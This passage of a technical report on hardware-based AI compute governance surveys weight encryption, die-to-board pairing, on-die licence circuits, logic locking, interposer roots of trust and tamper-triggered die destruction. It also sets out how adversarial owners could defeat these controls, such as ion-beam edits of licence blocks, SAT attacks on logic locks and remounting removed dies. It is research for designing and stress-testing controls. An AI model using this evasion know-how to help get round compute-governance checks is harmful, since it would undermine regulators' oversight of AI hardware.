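To run a job, the developer first encrypts the program and starting weights on a trusted computer. The security chip puts the IPU into trusted mode, clears the IPU's memory and issues an attestation. If the developer accepts the attestation and releases the keys, the security chip loads them into the encryption engines. Each core then fetches its part of the program in one-kilobyte blocks, and the engines decrypt and check every block before it enters the core's memory. The trained weights leave the chip encrypted.

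Vaswani and colleagues measured the slowdown by training image classifiers on a development board. The largest, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, or 3% longer. The smallest took 58% longer, but nearly all of that overhead came from setting up and closing down the trusted environment, and only 4% of it came from encryption during the run. The overhead should therefore be negligible for training runs that last days or weeks.

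The prototype was still open to physical attack. Its security chip sat on the board, so the keys crossed an exposed link to reach the IPU, and the connections between IPUs were unencrypted. Vaswani and colleagues say a later generation could fix both problems by moving the security chip's functions onto the die and adding encryption engines to the connections between IPUs.

Even that improved version would still work after removal from the board, because the protections apply only in trusted mode. A reset returns the IPU to normal mode, in which it runs unencrypted programs for whatever server it is connected to. This is fine for a cloud customer, who wants to keep a model secret and doesn't mind what the chip does afterwards. To satisfy a regulator, Graphcore would have had to make normal mode depend on a key too, so that the extensions also checked that the chip was still on its board.

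### The cost of encryption on an H100

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power an H100 would need to encrypt its traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals any alteration. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The check for alterations takes about half as much work again, for a total of roughly 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second, so for traffic of B bytes a second,

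share of computing power = 75 × B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

This formula gives the shares mentioned earlier: about 11% for memory traffic, 3% for NVLink (the links to other GPUs) and 0.5% for PCIe (the server connection). (The PCIe formula that Petrie and Aarne print repeats the memory's 3,000 gigabytes a second, but their result fits PCIe's 128.)

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. Encryption also needn't add much delay, because AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits that the circuit can generate before the data arrives. The designer has to ensure that the circuit never reuses a stream, because a single repetition could let an attacker infer the key.

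Encrypting memory traffic can slow an accelerator if the encryption engine is slower than the memory. Zuo and colleagues found that methods designed for ordinary processors slowed AI accelerators considerably for this reason. Their design reduced the performance loss to 5–7%, partly by storing encryption counters next to the data, which saves extra trips to memory. But the encryption engine is part of the accelerator, so this design can't be added to an existing unsecured die.

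A guarantee processor that only loads weights does much less work, because it decrypts them once and then leaves them in the accelerator's memory. At 10 gigabytes a second, it could fill the RNGD's 48 gigabytes in about five seconds. By the same formula, decrypting at that rate would take about 0.04% of an H100's computing power. Decryption therefore takes too little time and computing power to justify leaving weights unencrypted in storage.

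Petrie and Aarne also propose encrypting the traffic between accelerators to confine a training run to an approved group. Each guarantee processor would create a key for the data it sends and give that key only to approved recipients. A compromised member could still read whatever the others sent it. The restriction also disappears if the owner moves the dies to new boards, where the dies can exchange data unencrypted.

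### Protecting a model and governing compute

Encrypting a model's weights doesn't stop anyone from computing with the die. Weights are just one of the inputs that a die receives from its board. Encryption hides only the few inputs that contain that model's weights, out of all the inputs that make the die compute correctly. The die can still run every other model it could run before.

An adversary has good alternatives in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they trail the best proprietary models available to the public. For each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests, Raschka finds the day a proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable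 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Someone who removes a die but can't decrypt the best public model can therefore still run an open model that would have been the best about three months earlier. Raschka notes that the gap between open models and developers' unreleased models may be larger. In the report's cost model, downloading an open model adds almost nothing to the one-off or per-die cost.

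Running a large open model takes more than one die. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, occupies 500 gigabytes, which is more than the memory of ten RNGD cards. The adversary would need boards that connect the dies and software that divides the model among them. These are mostly one-off costs, and the adversary would avoid much of them by running a smaller model.

If the hardware supports training, the adversary doesn't need anyone's weights, because training can start from random numbers. Many analog and photonic chips only run models that other hardware has trained. An adversary who removes such a chip from the board gains little ability to train models, though the chip may free GPUs for training by taking over other work.

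Weight encryption also assumes that the adversary doesn't already have the weights. This assumption holds for a thief or a cloud company hosting somebody else's model, but the adversary in a treaty may be the state that trained the model and has a readable copy in its own storage. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention keeping the weights inside trusted environments from the start of training, so that even the developer can't read them. The state would then lose access to that model when the guarantee processor erased the key, but it would keep the dies.

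A regulator worried about one dangerous model could reasonably insist on encrypting its weights. But encryption is almost irrelevant to limiting the size of training runs or the total compute a state can use.

### Analog cells that keep their weights

On an ordinary accelerator, the readable weights disappear from memory soon after the power goes off. Many analog in-memory chips use non-volatile cells, which keep their contents without power. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (2020) explains that these cells have to hold the raw weights because the cells do the multiplying. The guarantee processor can receive an encrypted model but must decrypt it to program the cells. Anyone who then removes the die has a readable copy of the model.

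Attackers can extract the weights in several ways. According to *SNNGX* (2024), an attacker with probes can read resistive memory without turning the chip on. A thief who knew how to drive the chip might also be able to copy a model through the chip's normal inputs and outputs, with the random-input test that IBM's researchers used to check their programming. Drift would make the copy less accurate, though the usual corrections would recover some of the lost accuracy.

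An adversary needs to copy the model only to run it on other hardware. Once they restore the removed die's calibration, they can run the model on that die. They therefore get both the compute and the secret model, whereas removing a GPU gives them only the compute.

Several defences exist for dies that designers can still change. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) covers a group of them for memristors, a type of non-volatile cell that stores a weight as a resistance:

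- Repeated reading gradually degrades the stored values, so a thief can make only a limited number of measurements. The legitimate user has to keep reprogramming the cells for the same reason.
- The chip can store the weights encrypted and decrypt them each time it needs them. Encrypting only the most important weights lowers the cost.
- The designer can change how the cells represent the weights, so that a direct reading doesn't reveal them.
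- The weights can include a "fingerprint" of the device, which makes them useless on any other.

The fingerprint protects well against cloning but poorly against removal, because the removed die is the only device on which those weights work.

The overhead of such defences seems manageable. Rahman and Burleson (2025) simulated two mechanisms in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* and found that each added less than 10% to the array's area, delay and power. On an existing chip, the guarantee processor could instead overwrite the cells when it detects tampering, as it could with calibration settings in permanent memory.

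### Networks that need a key on the chip

Some researchers scramble a network's weights so that the network works only with a secret key on the chip. The idea is easiest to see in a binarized network, where every weight is +1 or −1. Suppose a circuit has to calculate the sum of wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ are the weights and xᵢ the inputs. The key is a list of random signs kᵢ, each +1 or −1. The chip stores the scrambled weights w′ᵢ = kᵢwᵢ and multiplies each input by the same sign. Because kᵢ² = 1,

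Σ w′ᵢ(kᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The result is correct even though the memory cells never hold the plain weights, which in-memory computing usually requires. With a wrong random key, about half the terms have the wrong sign and the result is close to noise.

*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) presents three ways to transform a binarized network with keys from a physical unclonable function (PUF). The aim is to keep models private with less overhead than homomorphic encryption.

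What happens after removal depends on where the key comes from. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) uses one grid of resistive cells as both the physical unclonable function (PUF) and the network. The user receives the encrypted weights along with a "challenge", an input that produces the right response only on that PUF. At each use, the chip sets up the grid as a PUF, applies the challenge, derives the key, decrypts the weights and runs the network.

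This ties the model to one die. If the die is removed from its board, the PUF goes with it, so an owner who has the encrypted weights and the challenge can still run the model. A designer could instead store the challenge in the guarantee processor and release it only at each authorised start. A removed die could then not decrypt the weights unless someone had recorded the challenge earlier.

Retraining is another way around a scrambled network. *SNNGX* proposes encrypting only some of a network's weights, and it assumes the attacker lacks the training data and can't retrain the network. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who buys a stolen device. A developer trying to escape a rule has the training data and the staff to use it, and could repair a partly scrambled network or train a replacement.

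Key-dependent networks also don't prevent the hardware from running other models. If the user can turn off the scrambling, an ordinary network will run. If the scrambling is permanent but as simple as the sign flips above, an adversary who can load weights and observe the results could probably work out the key and prepare other networks to work with it. Preventing this would require a proper cryptographic check on the die, which would mean building security into the die itself.

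### Chips with one model built in

A chip that can run only one model is the main exception to the rule that a removed die can run anything. The Toronto startup Taalas makes such chips by building a model's weights into the circuitry. Its first, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open model Meta released in 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that users can still change how much text the model handles at once and add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour.

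The HC1 gives up flexibility for speed. It produces nearly 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), and Taalas says this is 73 times the speed of an Nvidia H200 on a tenth of the power. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine its technology with AMD's GPUs. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, as 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

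For such a chip, controlling the model and controlling the compute are nearly the same thing. Someone who removes an HC1 from its board gets a very fast copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which matters little because the model is small, old and already public. They can't load Kimi K3.1 Pro or use the chip to train a new model from scratch. They could use adapters to change what the built-in model does, and perhaps to weaken its safety training, but it would still have the underlying abilities of an 8-billion-weight model.

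The important decision, which model to build into the chip, is therefore made before manufacture. CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to another, and that preparing a new design for manufacture takes about two months. A regulator could require approval of each model before the foundry makes those two layers. This rule would still work if someone separated the die from the guarantee processor, because rewiring a finished die to hold a different model is impractical.

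The same permanence is a disadvantage if the built-in model is dangerous. Taalas plans to put a frontier model on its second-generation hardware, the HC2. Encryption can't hide weights that are part of the circuitry, and someone with good enough imaging equipment might be able to read them. Anyone who removed the die could also run the model on another board without reading the weights. Keeping the weights secret would matter less over time, because open models could match the built-in one within months, but the die would go on running it for as long as the hardware lasted.

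## Pairing dies to boards, and the check this needs on the die

Withholding firmware or encrypting weights doesn't change the die, so it still works for anyone who supplies usable inputs. Pairing is meant to be stricter, with the manufacturer tying two components together so that the product stops working properly if somebody separates them. Phone and server makers already do this.

Pairing remains effective after someone removes a die from its board only if the die does some of the checking. A guarantee processor can confirm that it is connected to the right die, but an unsecured die has no circuit to confirm that it is on the right board. One published design for such a circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, a small addition to chips that have tens of billions.

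### Identification in one direction

Suppose that, at the factory, the guarantee processor sends the die a series of challenges, such as test inputs, and stores the responses. Each response r depends on the challenge c and on the die's physical parameters θ, which differ slightly from one die to the next:

r = h(c, θ)

At every startup, the guarantee processor repeats one of the challenges and compares the new response with the stored one. If they differ by more than ordinary noise, it keeps the power off. The die only has to differ measurably from other dies, so it needs no key or security circuit.

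The exchange in the other direction would go like this:

1. The die generates a random number and sends it to the board.
2. The guarantee processor computes a reply from that number and a secret key.
3. The die checks the reply against a key of its own.
4. If the reply is wrong or missing, the die blocks its own work.

Step 2 is easy for a guarantee processor. The other steps need a source of random numbers, a stored key with a circuit that can use it, and a switch that controls something the die can't work without. An unsecured die has none of these, so an adversary's board can skip the whole exchange and the die will still compute.

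Identifying the die is still worthwhile because it makes removal harder to hide. An owner who secretly moved a die to another board would want the guarantee processor to keep reporting no problems, and might put a broken or cheaper die in its place. A good fingerprint would detect the substitute.

A serial number makes a poor fingerprint because an adversary could program a substitute chip to report a copied number. Lenovo says that all its ThinkSystem servers with Intel Xeon Scalable or AMD EPYC processors support one such number, the protected identification number, which the operating system can read from the processor.

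Analog and photonic dies have a better option, because their calibration data also serve as a fingerprint. Two copies of IBM's 64-core chip are unlikely to need the same 49,000 or so converter settings. The guarantee processor could remeasure a few hundred of them at each start. It would have to allow for drift, so fixed manufacturing offsets would work better than memory-cell conductances.

A neighbouring chip can also take a fingerprint without any help from the die. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes small sensors on one chip that estimate the electrical impedance of the chip beside it and of the silicon layer beneath. Its layout has 32 of these sensors on a programmable chip. The method doesn't need the target to answer challenges, so it suits an unsecured die well. Impedance may also reveal tampering. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis*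 cites work by Mosavirik and colleagues in which almost any probing, polishing or scratching of a chip's surface changed the impedance of its power network.

Harrison and colleagues are sceptical of research on electrical fingerprints for circuit boards. They reviewed more than fifty attacks on boards and concluded that sound security architecture could have prevented most of them, and that much recent work on measurement therefore addresses solved problems. They are probably right about ordinary computers, but the architecture they recommend isn't available with an unsecured die, and measurement is one of the few tools left.

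### Component pairing in governance proposals

O'Gara and colleagues propose component pairing, in which components compare identifiers and "refuse to work with recombinant configurations". It is meant to counter attackers who leave a chip unaltered but exploit weaknesses where it connects to other parts, so that they can take a system apart and reassemble it differently. Their example is the Chinese trade in rebuilt gaming cards. O'Gara and colleagues say the same risk applies to the compute dies, memory and connecting layer inside a single accelerator.

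They give this idea only a sentence, and don't say which component would enforce the pairing. For the rebuilt gaming cards it would have to be the GPU, since the workshops throw the old board away. Nvidia's GPUs have a root of trust on the die that could do it. With an unsecured die, only the board could enforce the pairing, and the adversary has just replaced the board.

### How AMD ties a processor to a server maker

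AMD's server processors have a commercial version of the missing check, called Platform Secure Boot, which AMD described in a 2020 statement to the server review site ServeTheHome. The processors leave AMD's factory unlocked and will run on any maker's board. If a server maker uses the feature, its board sets one-time fuses inside the processor that permanently tie it to the maker's firmware-signing key. After that, the processor works only on boards that use the same key.

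ServeTheHome noticed this in 2018, when an EPYC processor that its reviewers had tried in a Dell server would no longer work in their other test machines. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* later confirmed that Lenovo also used the feature. A Lenovo manual lists an error message for a processor with its fuses set in a machine where the feature is off, and the first remedy it suggests is to put the original processor back.

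IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) explains what this relies on inside the chip. A small Arm-based co-processor starts first and keeps the main cores halted. It checks AMD's root key against a stored hash, then the board maker's key against AMD's, and then the first part of the firmware against the board maker's key. It releases the main cores only if every check passes. The chip's fuses record, among other things, identifiers for the board's maker and model.

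HPE's servers use some of the same AMD processors without the lock. The company first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself. HPE puts its root of trust in the management chip on its own board, which allows only authenticated firmware to run, and it sets no fuses in the processor. "The processors that ship with our servers are not locked to our platforms", it wrote. This closely resembles pairing a guarantee processor with an unsecured die. HPE's board can check firmware just as strictly as Dell's, but a processor removed from it will work elsewhere.

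For governance purposes, AMD's scheme would tie the processor to its board only loosely, even with the fuses set. The processor is tied to a company's signing key, so it will run on any of that company's boards that use the key. A home-made board carrying a copy of the signed firmware would probably also pass, because the co-processor checks the firmware and not the board. A regulator could address this by having the maker sign only firmware that stops without a fresh reply from the guarantee processor. The processor would accept no other firmware, so the requirement would apply on any board.

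Someone also has to set the fuses. IOActive tested machines including laptops from Acer, Lenovo and Huawei, and found the feature turned on in almost none of them. Acer replied that the feature was optional. IOActive also noted that the fuses can permanently disable the feature. The factory should therefore set a governed accelerator's fuses before anyone can divert the accelerator on its way to the board maker.

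### Parts pairing in phones

Apple's pairing of fingerprint sensors is closer to the two-way exchange described above. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, each built-in Touch ID sensor shares a secret key with one Secure Enclave, the security processor in the device's main chip. The factory installs the key, which is random and different for every pair. Whenever the two communicate, each contributes a random value to a temporary key, which they use to encrypt and authenticate the fingerprint data. The sensor must therefore be able to store a key and perform cryptography. Users can move a keyboard with a Touch ID sensor between computers, and Apple uses a separate block in the keyboard to pair it securely with the Mac.

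The phone applies the penalty, not the sensor. Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024) says that when a repairer installs another company's Face ID or Touch ID sensor, the phone disables authentication, but the part's unrelated functions, such as a button, still work. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple's longevity by design* (2024) quotes Apple's plan to deter theft: if a part came from a locked or lost iPhone, "we will restrict calibration for that part".

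This is a sensible way to deter thieves, because a stolen iPhone camera is worth little except in another iPhone, and Apple writes the software for all iPhones. It would fail against someone who builds the host device. An adversary who has removed an accelerator die designs the new board and writes its software, so the new host would not reject the die. Refusing to calibrate the die would not help for long, since the adversary can do the calibration.

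Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) also treats parts pairing as something the host does, defining it as a manufacturer's use of software to identify component parts through a unique identifier. For consumer electronics first made and sold after 1 January 2025, the law forbids manufacturers to use pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working replacement part. It exempts products that have never been on retail sale to consumers, which should cover most data-centre accelerators. But gaming cards are sold to consumers, so a scheme that tied their GPUs to their boards might break the law in Oregon, even if its purpose was to stop the transplant workshops.

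### The circuit that Petrie proposes

Instead of identifying the board, a check on the die can require permission for the die to run. Chipmakers already sell something similar. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences before they can use certain functions of a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND under which a GPU whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its performance.

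Petrie gives the most detailed design for such a check. His security block is a small circuit that controls logic the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls doesn't run. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it out of the chip. The owner forwards the nonce to an authoriser, perhaps a regulator, who signs it with a private key. The signed nonce is the licence. The block checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the logic stops until another licence arrives.

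The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years, authorisers would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any earlier one would then be about 10⁻²⁵. The public key is part of the chip's wiring and the block stores no secret, so an adversary who imaged every layer of the chip would learn nothing that helped to forge a licence.

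The pairing still holds if someone moves the die to another board. Removing the die cuts its power, which resets the allowance to zero, and the new board cannot produce a valid signature.

The guarantee processor could still attach to each nonce a signed statement that the enclosure is intact and the die's fingerprint matches, and the authoriser could issue licences only for nonces with such a statement. But a nonce doesn't show which die it came from, so an owner might try to pass nonces from a removed die through a guarantee processor still in its enclosure. To limit the benefit, the authoriser could give each guarantee processor enough licences for only one die, so that any licences the removed die used would leave too few for a die in its original place on the board.

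If the guarantee processor signed the licences itself, the accelerator could work without outside contact, which a regulator might prefer. But every die of a design has the same public key in its wiring, so all the guarantee processors would need the same private key, and an adversary who extracted it from one could license every die. Petrie also sketches a version in which each block has its own secret key, stored in antifuses (tiny links that a high voltage makes permanently conductive). That would suit a local guarantee processor better, though the die would hold secrets that someone might read out.

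Most of the block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites compact designs with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator might need only 70. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block takes up about 0.00005% of the chip, and 10,000 blocks take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

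*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the design as needing research and development, by which it means that the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. A licence check is also a kill switch, so the political objections to kill switches apply to it.

### Why Petrie wants thousands of blocks

A single block would be enough to stop an adversary who can only build boards. An adversary with better equipment might alter the die to make the block report a permanent allowance. They could do this with a focused ion beam, which chipmakers use to repair prototypes and which can cut or join individual wires. With only one block, the adversary needs one successful edit per die.

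With many blocks, the adversary has to repeat the edit across the chip without breaking anything. If each edit works with probability p, the chance that the die still works after n edits is pⁿ. For a very skilled adversary with a p of 0.999, that chance is 99.9% for a die with one block, 37% for a die with 1,000 blocks, and about 1 in 22,000 for a die with 10,000. Petrie also suggests placing the security transistors right beside the logic they control, which would lower p.

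The edits also add to the cost of each die. In the cost model used earlier, moving a die costs $400, and reuse stops being worthwhile at any scale if that figure exceeds $5,280. With 10,000 blocks to edit, the total would pass that limit if each edit cost more than 49 cents. Even an automated tool making one edit a minute would need about a week of continuous work per die.

These calculations favour the defender in one respect, because they assume that the adversary must deal with every block. Petrie writes in one place that disabling most of them would be enough. An AI accelerator consists largely of identical computing units, so an adversary who freed a quarter of them might be content with a quarter of the speed. A designer could reduce this risk by putting several blocks on each path that all the units share.

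Copying one circuit block 10,000 times does not protect against an attack that works on every copy. Any design flaw would be in all of them, and a stolen signing key would work on all of them. A disturbance in the supply voltage might reach many blocks at once, and a program might use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie's main answer is variety. Each chip could carry several independently designed blocks that use different cryptography and make their checks at random times. Several parties could share control of the signing key, and each batch of chips could have a different key.

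One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and a licence must supply the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After about 100 licences, an observer may know half of the secret. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year at one guess a second. That is probably too optimistic, because some nonces will select mostly bits that the observer knows. Averaged over random nonces, a guess succeeds with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, so a forgery would take about 1.8 million guesses, or a few weeks at the same rate. A larger secret would fix this but would need a larger block.

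*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the design's strength is its redundancy, but that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor's enclosure could provide that boundary, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences against editing.

### Dies with fewer or larger transistors

Petrie's 0.5% applies to one of the largest chips in production, but the dies most likely to be unsecured may be much smaller or made on older processes. The next table shows how many transistors the blocks would add, as a share of those in the original chip, if each block needs 40,000.

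| Transistors on the die | 1 block | 100 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 0.00005% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.004% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 40% | 4,000% |

A die with a billion transistors could easily carry 100 blocks but not 10,000. On a die with 10 million transistors, even 100 blocks would be a serious burden.

A die made on an older process would have fewer blocks, and each block would also be easier to attack. Petrie's first defence against editing is that AI accelerators have features smaller than 7 nanometres, which are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve. A die made on a 65- or 90-nanometre process has much larger features, so p would be higher and each edit would cost less.

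An analog in-memory chip at least has digital circuits and converters that a block could control. One block for each of the 64 cores in IBM's chip would take about 2.6 million transistors, and an adversary who wanted to use the whole chip would have to make 64 edits, far fewer than 10,000. But with the same $5,280 threshold, reuse would still be uneconomic if each edit cost more than about $76, which seems plausible for delicate work on an expensive machine.

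A purely optical die has no transistors, so the nearest place for a block is an electronic die in the same package. If the manufacturer builds the electronics and the optics on one die, a block could control the circuits that drive the heaters.

For most other dies, a few blocks would be much better than none. Even one block forces the adversary to alter every die it removes, and it uses a negligible fraction of the transistors on any chip that has hundreds of millions of them. A startup that finds 10,000 blocks unreasonable should still be willing to add one or ten.

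### Logic locking and remote activation

Logic locking, the digital technique that analog locking grew out of, dates from at least 2008. In the simplest version, the designer inserts gates that each pass a signal unchanged or invert it, depending on one bit of the key. With the wrong key, some signals arrive inverted and the results are wrong.

In a university lecture, Pearce (2026) describes how a factory receives a locked design and makes chips that don't work until the design's owner loads the key into each one. Pearce credits the idea to *EPIC*, a 2008 paper by Roy and colleagues. As with an analog lock, the guarantee processor could supply the key each time the chip starts.

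Logic locking has a poor record. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, presented an attack that recovers the key using SAT solvers, which are software for solving logical constraints. Shen and Zhou, in *Double DIP*, say the result showed that attackers could defeat every locking technique that existed at the time. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, write that such attacks made most schemes ineffective and led to a wave of new ones.

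Like the attack on analog locks, this one needs a working chip to compare against, which an accelerator's owner already has. Later designers tried to make the attack impractically slow. According to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026), schemes such as SARLock and SFLL make a wrong key cause errors on only a few inputs. Each comparison then reveals very little, and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially. But a wrong key that rarely causes errors works nearly as well as the right one. If it caused an error on one input in 2⁶⁴, a circuit that handled a billion inputs a second would make a mistake about once every 585 years. Such a lock would not protect an AI accelerator, since neural networks tolerate far more error than that. These schemes also leave recognisable structures in the circuit, which attackers can look for.

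*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) used existing attacks to break four kinds of locking, including two introduced after 2015, with little computation. Its own scheme, which includes a small block cipher, withstood the attacks the paper tried. Most new schemes have no reference implementation for outsiders to test, according to *LockForge* (2025), so it is hard to know how much confidence to place in them.

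Even an unbreakable lock would be unsuitable for an unsecured die, because the key is the same at every start and reaches the die in readable form. Even if every die had a different key, an adversary could record a die's key before moving the die to a new board, then load the key from that board. Petrie's block avoids this by requiring a new reply to every nonce.

### A check in the same package

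A startup might be unable to change its compute die, because the design is finished or because it buys the die from someone else. It could still put the check beside or beneath the die. Many large accelerators consist of several smaller dies (chiplets) mounted on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that connects them. An interposer can be passive, containing only wires, or active, containing logic as well.

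In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) review several years of work on using an active interposer as the root of trust for chiplets that have none. "2.5D" means that the chiplets sit side by side on the interposer. In the original proposal, also titled *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), a company buys powerful but untrusted chiplets on the open market and mounts them on an interposer from a factory it trusts. The interposer can use an old 65- or 90-nanometre process, so a country can probably make it domestically.

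The chiplets can reach memory and each other only through the interposer. Monitors at each entrance compare every read or write with a table of permissions and drop any the table doesn't allow. Another kind of monitor checks the messages that keep the chiplets' copies of shared data consistent. On a 64-core processor design, these message checks slowed standard benchmarks by about 4% on average. Programs with frequent cache misses slowed more, so an AI workload that constantly fetches data from memory might too. The logic occupies only 2.68% of the interposer. Moving the network and voltage regulators into the interposer reduced the total silicon area by 18.5%.

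This resembles the interlock in a flexHEG design, but removing the compute die from the board removes the interposer too. The interposer could hold a guarantee processor or a licence check like Petrie's, and since it can contain the voltage regulators, it could cut the power to the compute die. Williams and colleagues don't propose these uses. They leave secure boot to future work, and their assumed adversary is a malicious chiplet, not an owner who wants to take the package apart.

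The alternative is a security chiplet beside the compute die. Williams and colleagues criticise this because the security chiplet can monitor only what the network between the chiplets passes to it, and may itself come from an untrusted factory. Tashdid and Farheen (2025), in *SAFE-SiP*, object that such schemes require trust in the company that assembles the package and reveal each chiplet's identifying signature to other vendors. Their method needs no security chiplet and uses multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs.

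Related designs have followed. *AuthenTree* (2025) spreads the check over several chiplets and reports that the check takes under a microsecond and adds as little as 0.48% to the area. *InterPUF* (2026) puts the root of trust in the interposer and uses signal delays across it as a physical unclonable function. Both designs confirm that a package contains the right chiplets, which is useful against counterfeits, but neither makes an unsecured chiplet reject the wrong package.

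A check inside the package still works after someone desolders the package from its board, provided that something the compute die needs passes through the check. An active interposer meets this condition almost by definition, because it carries all the connections. A security chiplet beside the compute die fails it if the die's power and data lines run straight to the package's contacts, because a new board can then connect to those lines and bypass the chiplet.

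The check fails if an adversary removes the compute die from the package, which is the hardest of the three kinds of removal. Once off its interposer, the die is unsecured again. The adversary then needs a new interposer with contacts in exactly the right places. A passive one would do, and the adversary would pay to design it only once. The old manufacturing process that makes a trusted interposer affordable for the defender also makes a replacement affordable for the adversary.

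The obstacle for each die is that it may break when someone pries it loose and remounts it. Judging by the Shenzhen memory trade and the earlier yield figures, this risk makes reuse more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Impedance sensors like those in *ChipletQuake* might let the die check its surroundings without a key. A designer could put the sensors on the compute die, store the normal reading for its original interposer, and have the die stop when the reading changes. An adversary who moves the die would then have to imitate the original interposer's electrical behaviour or disable the sensors. Nobody seems to have built this for an accelerator, and ageing or heat might cause false alarms. The die would also need circuits to store the reading and stop the computation, so this would not work for a die that nobody can redesign.

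An interposer or security chiplet can protect a die without built-in security if the manufacturer hasn't packaged it yet. To put dies from accelerators already in use on secure interposers, the owner would first have to pry them out of their packages, and would lose some in the process, as would an adversary who tried to remove them.

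## Disabling the die when the enclosure is opened

A defender who can't add a check to a die can still try to ensure that nobody removes it in working order. This approach needs no security circuit on the die, so it could protect existing dies that lack one.

Researchers have destroyed many kinds of chip in tests, including a few Nvidia GPUs. But O'Gara and colleagues say that existing tamper protections still need extensive testing on high-performance AI chips. To destroy the die, the enclosure must also detect the intrusion, have power left, and act before the intruder can stop it.

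### Why erasing keys isn't enough

Most tamper responses exist to protect secrets. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, some mechanical cipher machines erased their key settings when someone opened the case. Banks later bought hardware security modules, which are small computers that hold cryptographic keys in a strong case. Early modules powered the key memory through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

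Erasing keys protects a module because a thief can't use the module without them, and because the memory holding them loses its contents when the power fails. An unsecured die needs no key, so it still works after the guarantee processor erases one. Erasing calibration constants, as discussed earlier, only delays reuse until someone measures them again.

Destroying a die takes energy at the moment of the attack, so the die survives if the mechanism's battery is flat. Cutting the power to a key memory, by contrast, erases it, which helps the defender.

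### Ways to destroy a die

Petrie and Aarne compare overvoltage, antifuses and heat as ways to disable the die. O'Gara and colleagues add fracture and acid. These methods differ mainly in what they require of the die.

| Method | Change to the die | Fits existing accelerators? | Closest published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvoltage from charged capacitors | None | Yes | Permanent damage to server processors |
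| Antifuses throughout the chip | Must be in the original design | No | None given in the flexHEG proposals |
| Heat from a reactive layer | None, but the layer must fit on or near it | Possibly | One silicon chip destroyed in under 10 milliseconds |
| Fracture by an expanding material | None, but the material must fit on or near it | Possibly | Thin silicon chip broken in under 10 seconds |
| Corrosion | None, but a sealed reservoir must fit near it | Possibly | Surface features of test chips destroyed |

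Overvoltage is the easiest method to retrofit. Capacitors inside the enclosure charge during normal operation and discharge into the chip's supply when the sensors detect tampering. Too high a voltage can break down the thin insulating layers in transistors, and too much current can displace the metal in the wiring. Hunt-Schroeder's *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* uses both effects deliberately and reports measurements from several test chips. Columbia University's *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* describes the same approach in a circuit from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell. That circuit destroys only the part of the chip that generates a key, so it wouldn't stop a compute die from computing.

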